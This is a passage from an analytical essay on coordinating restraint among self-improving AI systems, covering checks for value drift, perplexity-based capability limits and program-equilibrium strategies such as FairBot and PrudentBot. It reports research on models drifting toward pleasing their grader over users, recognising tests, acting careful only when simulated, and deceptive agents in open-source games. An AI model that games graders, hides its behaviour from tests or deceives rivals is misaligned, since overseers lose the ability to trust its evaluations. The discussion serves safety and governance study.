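A more useful sound check accepts a change only if it comes with a proof that the change is an improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a system of this kind in 2003, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after it finds a proof that the rewrite will help. The cautious system in Oesterheld's essay works the same way. If the rules of proof are reliable, the check never accepts a bad change, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many good ones. To prove that q improves on p, one may have to prove that p would run forever without producing the right output, and no fixed set of rules can prove every truth of that sort. (Löb's theorem, which limits how far a system can trust its own proofs, is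 a separate obstacle.)

Rivals who fear value drift should prefer a check that rejects some good changes to one that accepts bad ones. A stricter check protects a system's goals better, but it also rejects more good changes, so a system can gain more by evading it. In the numerical game, a prisoner's dilemma arose under a wider range of risks when fast methods had a bigger advantage over careful ones. A check that demanded proofs would reject almost every change to present neural networks.

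The alternative is to run tests and stop each one after a fixed time. Moser and colleagues prove that perfect checking is possible if the check only has to consider a limited number of candidates and what each does within T steps, because it can run them all. The candidate that defeated the earlier check would have to run this whole check inside itself. That takes more than T steps, because the check runs each candidate for up to T steps, so the candidate runs out of time and fails the test.

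This guarantee covers only the test score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of versions in which the test score rises at every step while the true score falls. For example, a system might face ten tasks, each with a time limit. The original version completes all ten correctly but finishes each one just after its limit, so it scores 0 on the test. Each new version completes one more task in time and gives up on another entirely.

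| Version | Correct in time | Correct but late | Failed | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A check that is sound and complete for the test score accepts all five updates, yet the system ends up able to do half of what it once could. The loss goes unnoticed because it appears only past the test's time limit, not because any version is trying to deceive anyone. A system's values could erode unnoticed in the same way if the damage appeared only in projects longer than any test.

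A longer test would reveal the loss at once, since the late answers would count again. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest quick tests for each update and occasional longer ones. They leave open how much damage could build up between long tests if the system proposing the updates learns the schedule. An agreement could make the schedule random and require each party to keep its old versions so that it can restore them.

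Even an imperfect check could greatly reduce the risk of drift. Suppose again that each improvement carries a 2% risk of drift, and that a check catches nine drifts in ten. The risk per improvement falls to 0.2%, and the chance of at least one drift in a hundred improvements falls from 87% to 18%. This calculation assumes that the misses are independent, but in the series above they aren't, because the same blind spot lets every bad update through.

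### How training changes motives

This kind of drift matters more if systems' motives change as they improve. Some evidence from reinforcement learning, where a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, suggests that they do.

Usually the behaviour that earns a high score is also what users want, so it is hard to tell which of the two a model is pursuing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates them by teaching a model that its grader rewards one thing and its users or developers want another, then observing which it does. The team, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, applied this method to versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded.

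The comparison is between stages of the same run, so the training probably caused the shift. But this was one run of a model that is now well behind the frontier, and safety training might have prevented or reversed the change. The models also acted on beliefs that the researchers had given them, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how often the motive would affect ordinary work.

If the result holds more generally, it is a problem for any check that relies on tests, because a model that acts to please its grader will tend to do well on a test of its values if it knows it is being graded. The method of Højmark and colleagues avoids part of this problem by requiring different actions to please the grader and to please the user. Rivals could run it before and after each major change as part of an agreed check, but it would find only the kind of drift that somebody had thought to look for.

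### Perplexity as a limit on level

Rivals could agree to limit capability without determining what is happening to a system's motives, but they would need a measure of capability that they all accept. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that developers should use it to compare their models.

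A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. To calculate perplexity, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results over a long text. This average is called the log-perplexity, or loss, and lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to this average.

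OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). With natural logarithms, the usual choice, these figures mean that the models gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. ("Typical" here means the geometric average.)

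Such small differences matter because predicting text well takes many kinds of knowledge. Pachocki thinks a model's intelligence comes mainly from training it to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge amount of text. In this view, most other techniques only put that intelligence to use.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability reaches 50%, and says that nobody knows what they will be. He also predicts that in that range the main methods for auditing a model's alignment will get worse, and models will more often recognise when they are being tested or trained. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the passage in full. Pachocki proposes that developers commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross a limit until people's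 ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone. One example is a replacement for today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before answering.

The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where new capabilities will appear, not a proposed limit. Pachocki names neither a first limit nor a starting date (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the proposal. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), Pachocki thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, and that capabilities could then advance faster than monitoring and safety.

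There may be little time to choose a limit. Cotra and Denain analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the recent one.

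Perplexity is an attractive basis for limiting self-improvement because it is measured the same way whether people or machines did the work. It also reflects gains from better methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) includes a reaction from a METR employee, speaking personally, who called perplexity a much better basis than computing power for this reason.

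### Progress that perplexity misses

OpenAI measured the perplexity of its models after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. Kaplan supports both shared measures and the publication of loss figures, and his reply included Anthropic's own loss curve.

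Kaplan's best evidence comes from OpenAI's figures. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the comparison of each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
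| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ by no more than about 0.002, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

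OpenAI's longer record fits this conclusion. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that perplexity barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A perplexity limit that GPT-4 only just met would have allowed most of that progress.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights two of Kaplan's concerns about a limit on pretraining: developers would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train. The results of Højmark and colleagues make the first concern look more serious, since reinforcement learning was the stage that shifted the models' motives. A rule on level could therefore push rivals towards the methods that a rule on method would most need to restrict.

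In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue if a limit held perplexity fixed. The estimate used 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's capability score from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models as a group. About 52% of the progress would therefore have continued, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

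Ivanov infers that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, and warns that this may not apply to the leading closed models. The effect would probably be smaller, because developers under a limit would move people and computing power from pretraining to whatever remained legal. Still, halving the speed of progress would be a much stronger restraint than the unilateral pauses that developers tried in 2026.

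Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on Davidmanheim's post, objects to limiting models and would rather limit research, because developers would keep finding better methods while their models stayed at the limit. A party that later abandoned the agreement could then apply those methods all at once, which would shorten the breakout time, meaning the time a defector needs to gain a decisive lead. Stein-Perlman also doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Pachocki's proposal depends on such evidence, because without a definite milestone the parties would have to either stop indefinitely or argue about when to resume.

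### Comparing and manipulating the figures

Even if perplexity were the right measure, two laboratories' figures may not be comparable, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative log-probabilities add up to 800 for each. If one model splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.67, and the second seems to have passed the range that Pachocki warned about.

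Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic look closer to any limit. OpenAI may have the same problem across its own models, since it changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. In response to this kind of objection, OpenAI staff said that adjusting the measure isn't hard. They are right about the arithmetic, since dividing by characters instead of tokens would give both models in the example the same score. Ivanov's study made a correction of this sort.

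Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI used unpublished text from its own codebase, and Kaplan notes that each laboratory measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. A rival can't repeat a measurement on text it doesn't have. But if the rivals agreed on a public text, models could train on it. Ivanov used text that appeared after all the models had finished training, and an inspector could do something similar by choosing new text on the day of the test.

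Kaplan also considers loss easy to game. Companies normally want their models to look good on a benchmark, but under a limit they would want them to look worse, which is much easier to arrange. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens, but it could otherwise be arbitrarily capable.

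A subtler way to stay within a perplexity limit would be to make a model overconfident. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate model, because a more confident model must also be correspondingly more accurate to score better. For example, if two models each choose between two answers, one that is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident has a log-perplexity of 0.50, while one that is right 85% of the time but always 99% confident has a log-perplexity of 0.70. The second model is more accurate, but its higher perplexity makes it look worse and would keep it further from the limit.

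Davidmanheim thinks perplexity would be harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that a developer could manipulate it fairly trivially by sabotaging a model's performance on a particular text. Testing the model on fresh text chosen by an inspector would make this kind of sabotage harder. It wouldn't help against a model that was overconfident about everything, so the inspector would also have to test accuracy.

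Kaplan would replace the single limit with three kinds of measurement: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the laboratories would verify them. This would cover reinforcement learning and catch some of the research that Stein-Perlman worries about. But it would replace a number that anyone can calculate with estimates that experts dispute. When METR assessed the speed-up at Anthropic, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

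### Pausing when a model fails a test

A limit can also apply to particular dangers instead of general capability. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws or designing biological weapons. Their scheme has five steps:

1. A developer tests its model.
2. If the model fails, the developer stops training and deploying it, along with any similar models.
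3. Other developers learn of the failure, and pause work on their own similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous ability and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme could be voluntary and rely on public pressure, or rest on an agreement between developers, contracts with a single auditor that tests every developer's models, or law. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 98% agreed that developers should run such tests, and 93% that they should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities.

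A joint pause sets a developer back less than pausing alone, because its rivals don't overtake it in the meantime. But this protection depends on which models count as similar, which Alaga and Schuett leave open. If only the leader has a model advanced enough to fail the test, a narrow definition would let everyone else carry on and catch up, so the leader would have a reason to avoid running it. Alaga and Schuett also don't specify how dangerous a result has to be to trigger a pause. They warn that an agreement among competitors to stop work could violate antitrust law, and suggest that passing notifications through a third party might help.

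For self-improvement, the test could check whether a system can improve itself without help, and every party would have to stop near the point where its system can. Such a test has a more definite meaning than a perplexity score. But it covers only dangers that someone has foreseen, and Pachocki warns that developers may have no tests for the capabilities that come next. Perplexity might give some warning of these capabilities without showing what they are.

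### What a rival could check

To verify compliance with a rule on method, a rival needs a record of every change, the result of the check on each, and assurance that there were no other changes. The results are the easiest of these to verify. A computer can check a proof, however hard it was to find, and a rival with copies of the old and new versions can rerun any timed test, though those copies would also reveal the improvements. But even if every recorded change passed its check, there may have been others that were never checked.

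Verifying a limit on capability level requires much less. An inspector needs access to the model and some fresh text to test it on, but doesn't need to know how the model became so capable. The test would also reveal an earlier breach, as long as the model tested is the rival's most capable one. But the result doesn't show whether the model's goals have drifted, and rivals can use exact scores to work out how close the race is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, that knowledge usually made the race more dangerous.

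An inspector could avoid this problem by reporting only whether a model is above or below the limit. METR's work at Anthropic is a partial precedent. Despite Anthropic's redactions, METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to say whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. A rival might accept such a verdict if it trusted the inspector, but it would not see most of the evidence.

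The parties could also watch how their rivals do research. Anthropic expects its published measurements, such as the share of its research that AI performs, to change if developers coordinate on slowing down. If a company said it had slowed down but its figures stayed the same, its competitors would have reason to question the claim.

Combining the two kinds of rule would reduce the number of difficult inspections. Each party could improve freely up to a set level of capability, with occasional measurements to confirm that it hadn't gone further. Before anyone crossed that limit, every party would have to submit its current system to the full check for value drift. Drift could still occur between successive limits, so they would need to be close enough together that a party whose goals had changed couldn't yet do much with its new abilities.

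## Making each system's restraint depend on the other's program

Agreeing on what counts as careful improvement doesn't give either system a reason to stick to it. In the numerical game with q at 0.8, each system gets 0.60 if both are careful and 0.48 if both go fast, but one that goes fast alone gets 0.74 and leaves its rival with 0.244. Each system therefore gains by breaking a plain promise to be careful, and one that makes an unbreakable promise alone risks ending up with 0.244.

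A conditional promise, such as "I'll be careful if you are", protects its maker from being left behind. People often make such promises. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the examples of legal contracts, in which each side's commitment depends on the other's, and sellers who match their competitors' prices. But if two systems choose at the same time, neither can wait to see what the other does. If each choice depends on the other, it isn't obvious that either system ever reaches a decision.

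Programs can escape this circle because one program can read another before either acts. In a program game, each system submits a program to choose between careful and fast improvement on its behalf. Each program receives the other's text, then outputs "careful" or "fast". The payoffs are the same as before, but a system can now submit a program whose output depends on the other program's text.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

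The simplest conditional program is careful if the other program is identical to itself, and fast otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Researchers described it as early as the 1980s, and Tennenholtz made it the basis of a general theory in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Tennenholtz took the idea from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

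If both systems submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both are careful and each gets 0.60. If one system submits any other program, the texts no longer match, so the remaining CliqueBot goes fast. The system that switched then gets 0.48 if its new program goes fast and 0.244 if it is careful. Neither system can gain by switching alone, so two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium. This makes mutual restraint stable even when the game is played only once and neither reputation nor a court enforces it.

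The weakness of this approach is that the programs must be identical. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld points out that two CliqueBots will race against each other if one has an extra space, or if one has the same rule written in reverse order ("if the programs differ, go fast, otherwise be careful"). Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A CliqueBot could carry a list of other acceptable programs, but somebody would have to decide in advance which ones to include.

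How much this matters depends on whether the rivals can talk to each other. Oesterheld says in the interview that two players can sometimes agree on a text and both submit it. But two AI systems that different developers built at different times, without coordinating, would almost certainly fail the comparison even if both were willing to be careful.

### Proving that the rival will be careful

A more flexible program would base its choice on what the rival does, regardless of how the rival's code is written. FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues describe, searches for a mathematical proof that the rival will be careful towards it. It is careful if it finds one and goes fast otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no rival can go fast against a careful FairBot.

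It is much less clear what happens when two FairBots meet. Each is careful only if it can prove that the other will be. Both being careful would be consistent with their rules, but so would both finding no proof and going fast. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, settles the matter. It concerns any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic:

*If the system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", then it can prove p.*

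A formal system can't generally prove that whatever it proves is true, so the theorem's premise is stronger than it looks. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, and Löb's theorem follows from that result. Suppose the system proves "if p is provable, then p is true", and add the assumption that p is false. The enlarged system can then prove that the original one doesn't prove p. This amounts to proving that adding "p is false" causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. The assumption that p is false therefore leads to a contradiction, so the original system proves p.

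Suppose two FairBots, perhaps written in different programming languages, interact. Let A be the statement that the first is careful, and B the statement that the second is.

1. The first FairBot is careful if it finds a proof of B, and the second if it finds a proof of A. So if B is provable, A is true, and if A is provable, B is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
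3. By steps 1 and 2, if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
4. Arithmetic can prove step 3, since it follows from the text of the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove "A and B".

Each FairBot finds the proof it was looking for, so both are careful. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. The two programs can use different rules of proof, as long as both sets of rules can prove everything the argument needs.

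A pair of FairBots is also an equilibrium with the numerical game's payoffs. A system facing a FairBot gets 0.60 if it is provably careful. Otherwise, the FairBot goes fast and the system gets at most 0.48.

### Taking advantage of unconditional restraint

FairBot is also careful towards a program that is always careful, so it gets 0.60 when it could have got 0.74 by going fast. PrudentBot, another program from the same paper, gets the 0.74. It is careful only if it can prove both that the rival will be careful towards it and that the rival would go fast against a program that always goes fast. An always-careful program doesn't meet the second condition, so PrudentBot goes fast against it.

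That test needs a slightly stronger proof system. To be careful towards FairBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot goes fast against an always-fast program. FairBot would be careful there only if arithmetic proved the false statement that the always-fast program is careful. Ruling out such a proof requires proving that arithmetic is consistent, which can't be done within arithmetic itself. PrudentBot therefore takes the consistency of arithmetic as an extra axiom for this test. It is then careful towards both FairBot and other PrudentBots.

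The payoffs to the program in each row are:

| | Always careful | Always fast | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always careful** | 0.60 | 0.244 | 0.60 | 0.244 |
| **Always fast** | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| **FairBot** | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **PrudentBot** | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three against every rival in the table. Exploiting unconditionally careful programs benefits PrudentBot and also helps keep restraint conditional. Where every program is careful, an unconditionally careful one does as well as a FairBot, so such programs can spread until they are common enough for an always-fast program to exploit. PrudentBot puts them at a disadvantage from the start.

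Exploiting unconditionally careful systems could backfire if there are more than two parties. One of the strategies in Glass (2026), *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, treats each rival as that rival would treat an unconditional cooperator. A program using this strategy, a "protector", would be careful towards FairBot but race against PrudentBot. With the payoffs used here, PrudentBot gets 0.14 more than FairBot from each unconditionally careful rival and 0.12 less from each protector. PrudentBot therefore does better than FairBot only if there are more than six unconditionally careful systems for every seven protectors.

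### Proofs of limited length

The argument for FairBot assumes an unlimited search for proofs, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) studies a FairBot that checks only proofs shorter than k characters.

Two such programs would both be careful, but most people first answer that they would race. They expect each program to search for a proof that the other will be careful and reach its search limit without finding one, because neither is instructed to trust the other without proof. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists asked this question without a hint, including Critch, got it wrong at first.

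Two FairBots with limit k are in fact both careful once k is large enough. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Roughly, suppose a proof system can prove that, for every k, the statement p(k) is true if it has a proof within a certain length. If that length grows fast enough with k, the system can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. When p(k) is the statement that both FairBots are careful, there is a proof short enough for them to find.

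Critch extends the result to programs that were written independently and have different limits on proof length. Each program has to be careful whenever it finds a proof that its rival will be careful, and must allow for longer proofs when the rival's program is longer. Any two such programs are careful towards each other once their limits are high enough.

The theorem guarantees that a short enough proof exists, but a program still has to find it. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 100⁵⁰ texts of 50 characters, far too many to check, so a practical program would need a more efficient way to search. Large neural networks make the problem harder because it is hard to prove things about them. Glass considers formal verification hopeless in practice for an arbitrary program written by an adversary.

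### Running the rival's program

Instead of relying on proofs, a system could run the rival's program. If both programs did only this, neither would finish, because each would run a copy of the other, which would run a copy of the first, and so on. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program limit itself with a small probability ε, without running the rival's program. Otherwise, it runs the rival's program, with itself as the opponent, and does whatever the rival does.

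Suppose two such programs meet and ε is 0.05. Each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the number of runs, counting the first, averages 1/0.05, or 20. The chain continues beyond 100 runs about 0.6% of the time. Whenever it ends, the last program is careful, the program that ran it copies that choice, and each earlier program does the same, back to the first. Both systems are therefore careful every time, and each gets 0.60.

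An always-fast program does worse. Oesterheld's program is careful towards it 5% of the time and otherwise sees it go fast and does the same:

0.05 × 0.74 + 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.493

A program doesn't gain by cheating occasionally either, since one that goes fast at random one time in ten gets about 0.58. Lowering ε reduces the gain from racing but lengthens the chain. At ε = 0.01, an always-fast program gets 0.483 and the chain averages 100 runs. If ε is above about 0.46, the program is so often careful without looking at the other program that always going fast becomes the better choice.

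Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. This program instead copies the opponent's move in a simulation, so the game itself needs to be played only once.

The simulation-based program can also cooperate with FairBot. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) studies such combinations. If FairBot could prove that the simulating program would be careful, FairBot would be careful too. The simulating program would then be careful, either by copying FairBot or without simulating it. So a proof that the simulating program would be careful implies that it would be. This implication is the premise needed to prove, by Löb's theorem, that both programs will be careful. Two developers could therefore choose different methods and still have systems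 that cooperate.

Simulation works even on programs that nobody understands, such as neural networks. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* notes that it can take a long time, and twenty runs of a frontier AI system's decision could be expensive. A more serious problem is that simulation only works if the program cannot tell it is being simulated. A system that could tell would be careful in every simulation and fast in reality, and would get 0.74. Pachocki's warning that models will recognise tests more often applies here too.

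### Which agreements are possible

Tennenholtz proved a general result, known as a folk theorem by analogy with similar results for repeated games. A combination of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can reach it by choosing their strategies independently and each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff.

The proof uses a longer version of CliqueBot. The program contains an agreed strategy and a punishment for each player. If all the texts match, everyone follows the agreement. If one player's text differs, the others carry out the punishment for that player. Tennenholtz's programs contain no loops, so each always finishes.

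In the numerical game, the worst punishment is to go fast, which still leaves the rival with a payoff of 0.48. Any agreement that gives both systems at least 0.48 is therefore possible. One is mutual restraint, and another lets one system go fast a third of the time while the other is always careful, which gives them about 0.65 and 0.48. The theorem doesn't rule out the less fair agreement, so rivals still have to bargain over which program to submit.

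Simulation-based programs can't reach every outcome the theorem allows. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes two problems that arise with three players. If each program simulates both of the others, each run starts an average of 2 − 2ε new ones. When ε is 0.05, that average is 1.9, so the tenth level of simulation contains more than 600 runs on average, and the process may never end. Simulating one randomly chosen rival avoids this growth but can make it impossible to tell who is to blame, because a simulated rival may be going fast only to punish the third player.

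Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation to run. Each simulated program receives a shortened sequence, so the process has to end. With this shared randomness, programs that simulate each other can achieve almost the full range of payoffs, except those that give a player no more than it could guarantee itself if the others tried to punish it. Without shared randomness, they can't reach some equilibria, and nobody has determined exactly which ones they can reach. Rivals could probably take the numbers from a public source that none of them controls.

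### Language models as readers

For a long time, programs were bad at reading one another's code. Glass recalls a 2013 tournament for programs that could read their opponents' source code. Attempts to analyse the code failed so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played randomly. Language models offer another approach because they can read unfamiliar code and predict what it will do, though they make mistakes.

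Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this ability on 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Twelve models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the names of the strategies, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a random string. All these models are now well behind the frontier.

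Even an error rate of 12% would be tolerable in the numerical game if the errors were random. Suppose each system is careful when it judges its rival to be conditionally careful, and misjudges 12% of the time in either direction. Two such systems get about 0.58 each, while an always-fast system facing one of them gets 0.51. Racing would become the better choice only if the error rate reached about 27%.

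However, a cheat could write its program to be misread. If honest systems were still misread 12% of the time, a cheat would gain if it fooled its rival more than about 37% of the time. The programs in the test weren't written to deceive a language model, so the 88% is weak evidence of how often a cheat would succeed.

A second experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did include deception. Agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, then rewrote them after seeing the opponent's last program and the results. Each contest lasted ten such generations, with ten runs per pairing. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of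 the other's colour.

The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents but didn't score much higher than those opponents. A simulation then modelled a population in which types with higher average scores spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score took over from every starting mix.

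This shows that language models can write conditional programs and adapt them to an opponent, but it is weaker evidence that transparency produces cooperation. Each program played ten rounds, so ordinary reciprocity could sustain cooperation without the programs reading each other's code. The programs relied most on the opponent's code in the first generation and much less afterwards.

Glass uses strategies written in plain English instead of code. Nine strategies, each a short document, took turns either sharing a sum equally with another strategy or keeping it all. The model Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and determined what each strategy would do. The winner was "share if and only if the recipient would share with this strategy", and always keeping the money came last. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, reached the same decision in more than 96% of cases.

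By sharing, the giver in this game lost only about a fifth as much utility as the recipient gained. (Utility rises more slowly as the sum grows.) In the numerical game, a system that is careful towards a careful rival loses 0.14 and the rival gains 0.356, so the loss is about two-fifths of the gain. Towards a fast rival, the loss is about nine-tenths of the gain. A mistaken judgment would therefore do more damage in a self-improvement race, relative to the possible gains from cooperation.

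Rivals could also hand the decision to a third party. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, telling each to maximise its own points. Without help, the models captured about 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. They captured 70% when they could let a mediator choose for them. The mediator follows a published plan, which can make cooperation conditional on everyone taking part. With contracts that let players pay each other for their choices, the models captured 80%. In a simulation where users switched to whichever models did best, both mechanisms reached nearly 100%.

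A mediator does the same job as CliqueBot, since the players only have to check that they have all handed their decisions to the same plan, and nobody has to understand a neural network. But the mediator needs real control over whether each system improves carefully, and in these experiments the researchers simply gave it that control.

### From one move to many

In a program game, each player submits a program once, the programs run, and the game ends. A program can't change between when its rival reads it and when it acts. But a self-improving system makes a long series of decisions, and each improvement may rewrite the program its rival has read.

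Self-improvement causes the most trouble for CliqueBot. Two identical systems that improve separately would stop being identical after their first improvements, however careful, and would then start to race. FairBot would need a new proof after each change, or a proof that also covered later versions. A simulation shows only what the current version would do.

Present systems aren't readable programs, a problem that Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call a "representational bottleneck" in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. They instead have language models write each agent's strategy as source code and repeatedly rewrite it in response to the other's. This worked in several coordination games and a cooperative food-gathering task. The players' interests largely coincide in those settings, so the results are little evidence of how a rival with a reason to cheat would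 behave.

A simulation needs a working copy of the whole system, and sharing that copy would also give away the system's improvements. It would be easier to share a gatekeeper, a short, fixed program that the rivals write together to decide which updates a system may adopt. If the rival runs an identical gatekeeper, the program might allow only updates that pass the agreed check for value drift. Otherwise, it would lift the restriction. CliqueBot's demand for an exact match would then do little harm, since the gatekeeper's text never has to change and both sides know it in advance. The rest of each system could stay private. But the gatekeeper's text alone can't show the rival that the program is really running or that no update can bypass it, so the rival would need other evidence.

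Having many moves also helps, because a system can respond to a breach. Suppose the rivals play the numerical game repeatedly with the same payoffs, and each goes fast permanently once the other has gone fast. A system that cheats gains 0.14 in the first round and loses 0.12 in every later one. Cheating brings no expected net gain if the chance of another round is always at least 0.14/0.26, or about 54%. Restraint could then last without either system reading the other's program, as long as each can see what the other did.

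In a race, though, one fast improvement may give a system that cheats a decisive lead, leaving its rival unable to respond effectively in the next round. The 54% is best understood as the chance that a breach leaves the victim able to retaliate. Reading the other system's program matters most when that chance is low, because it lets a rival react before the breach.

Real systems also change through training, in many small steps, and may never submit a finished program. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) adapts program games to this case. Each player has an adjustable number, and its chance of cooperating depends on its own number plus γ times the other player's. Each player repeatedly changes its number in the direction that raises its own payoff. When γ is 0, neither player responds to the other's number, and this learning leads to defection in a prisoner's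 dilemma.

When the systems are responsive enough to each other, the same selfish learning leads towards cooperation. If both players start out equally likely to be careful or fast, then at the payoffs in the numerical game, a small increase in a system's own chance of being careful lowers its payoff by 0.188 per unit, while the same increase in its rival's chance raises it by 0.308. Becoming more careful therefore benefits a system if its rival responds by more than 0.188/0.308, so γ has to exceed about 0.61. This threshold holds only near that starting point, and both players have to see each other's numbers in full.

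Learning may also fail to produce this responsiveness. Todorov and colleagues let the equivalent of γ in a small neural network change during training. Players that started above the threshold cooperated, but those that started with no response to each other didn't reliably learn to respond. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier study in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning also failed to cooperate. The developers of two racing systems would therefore probably have to build in conditional restraint from the start.

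### When racing is also an equilibrium

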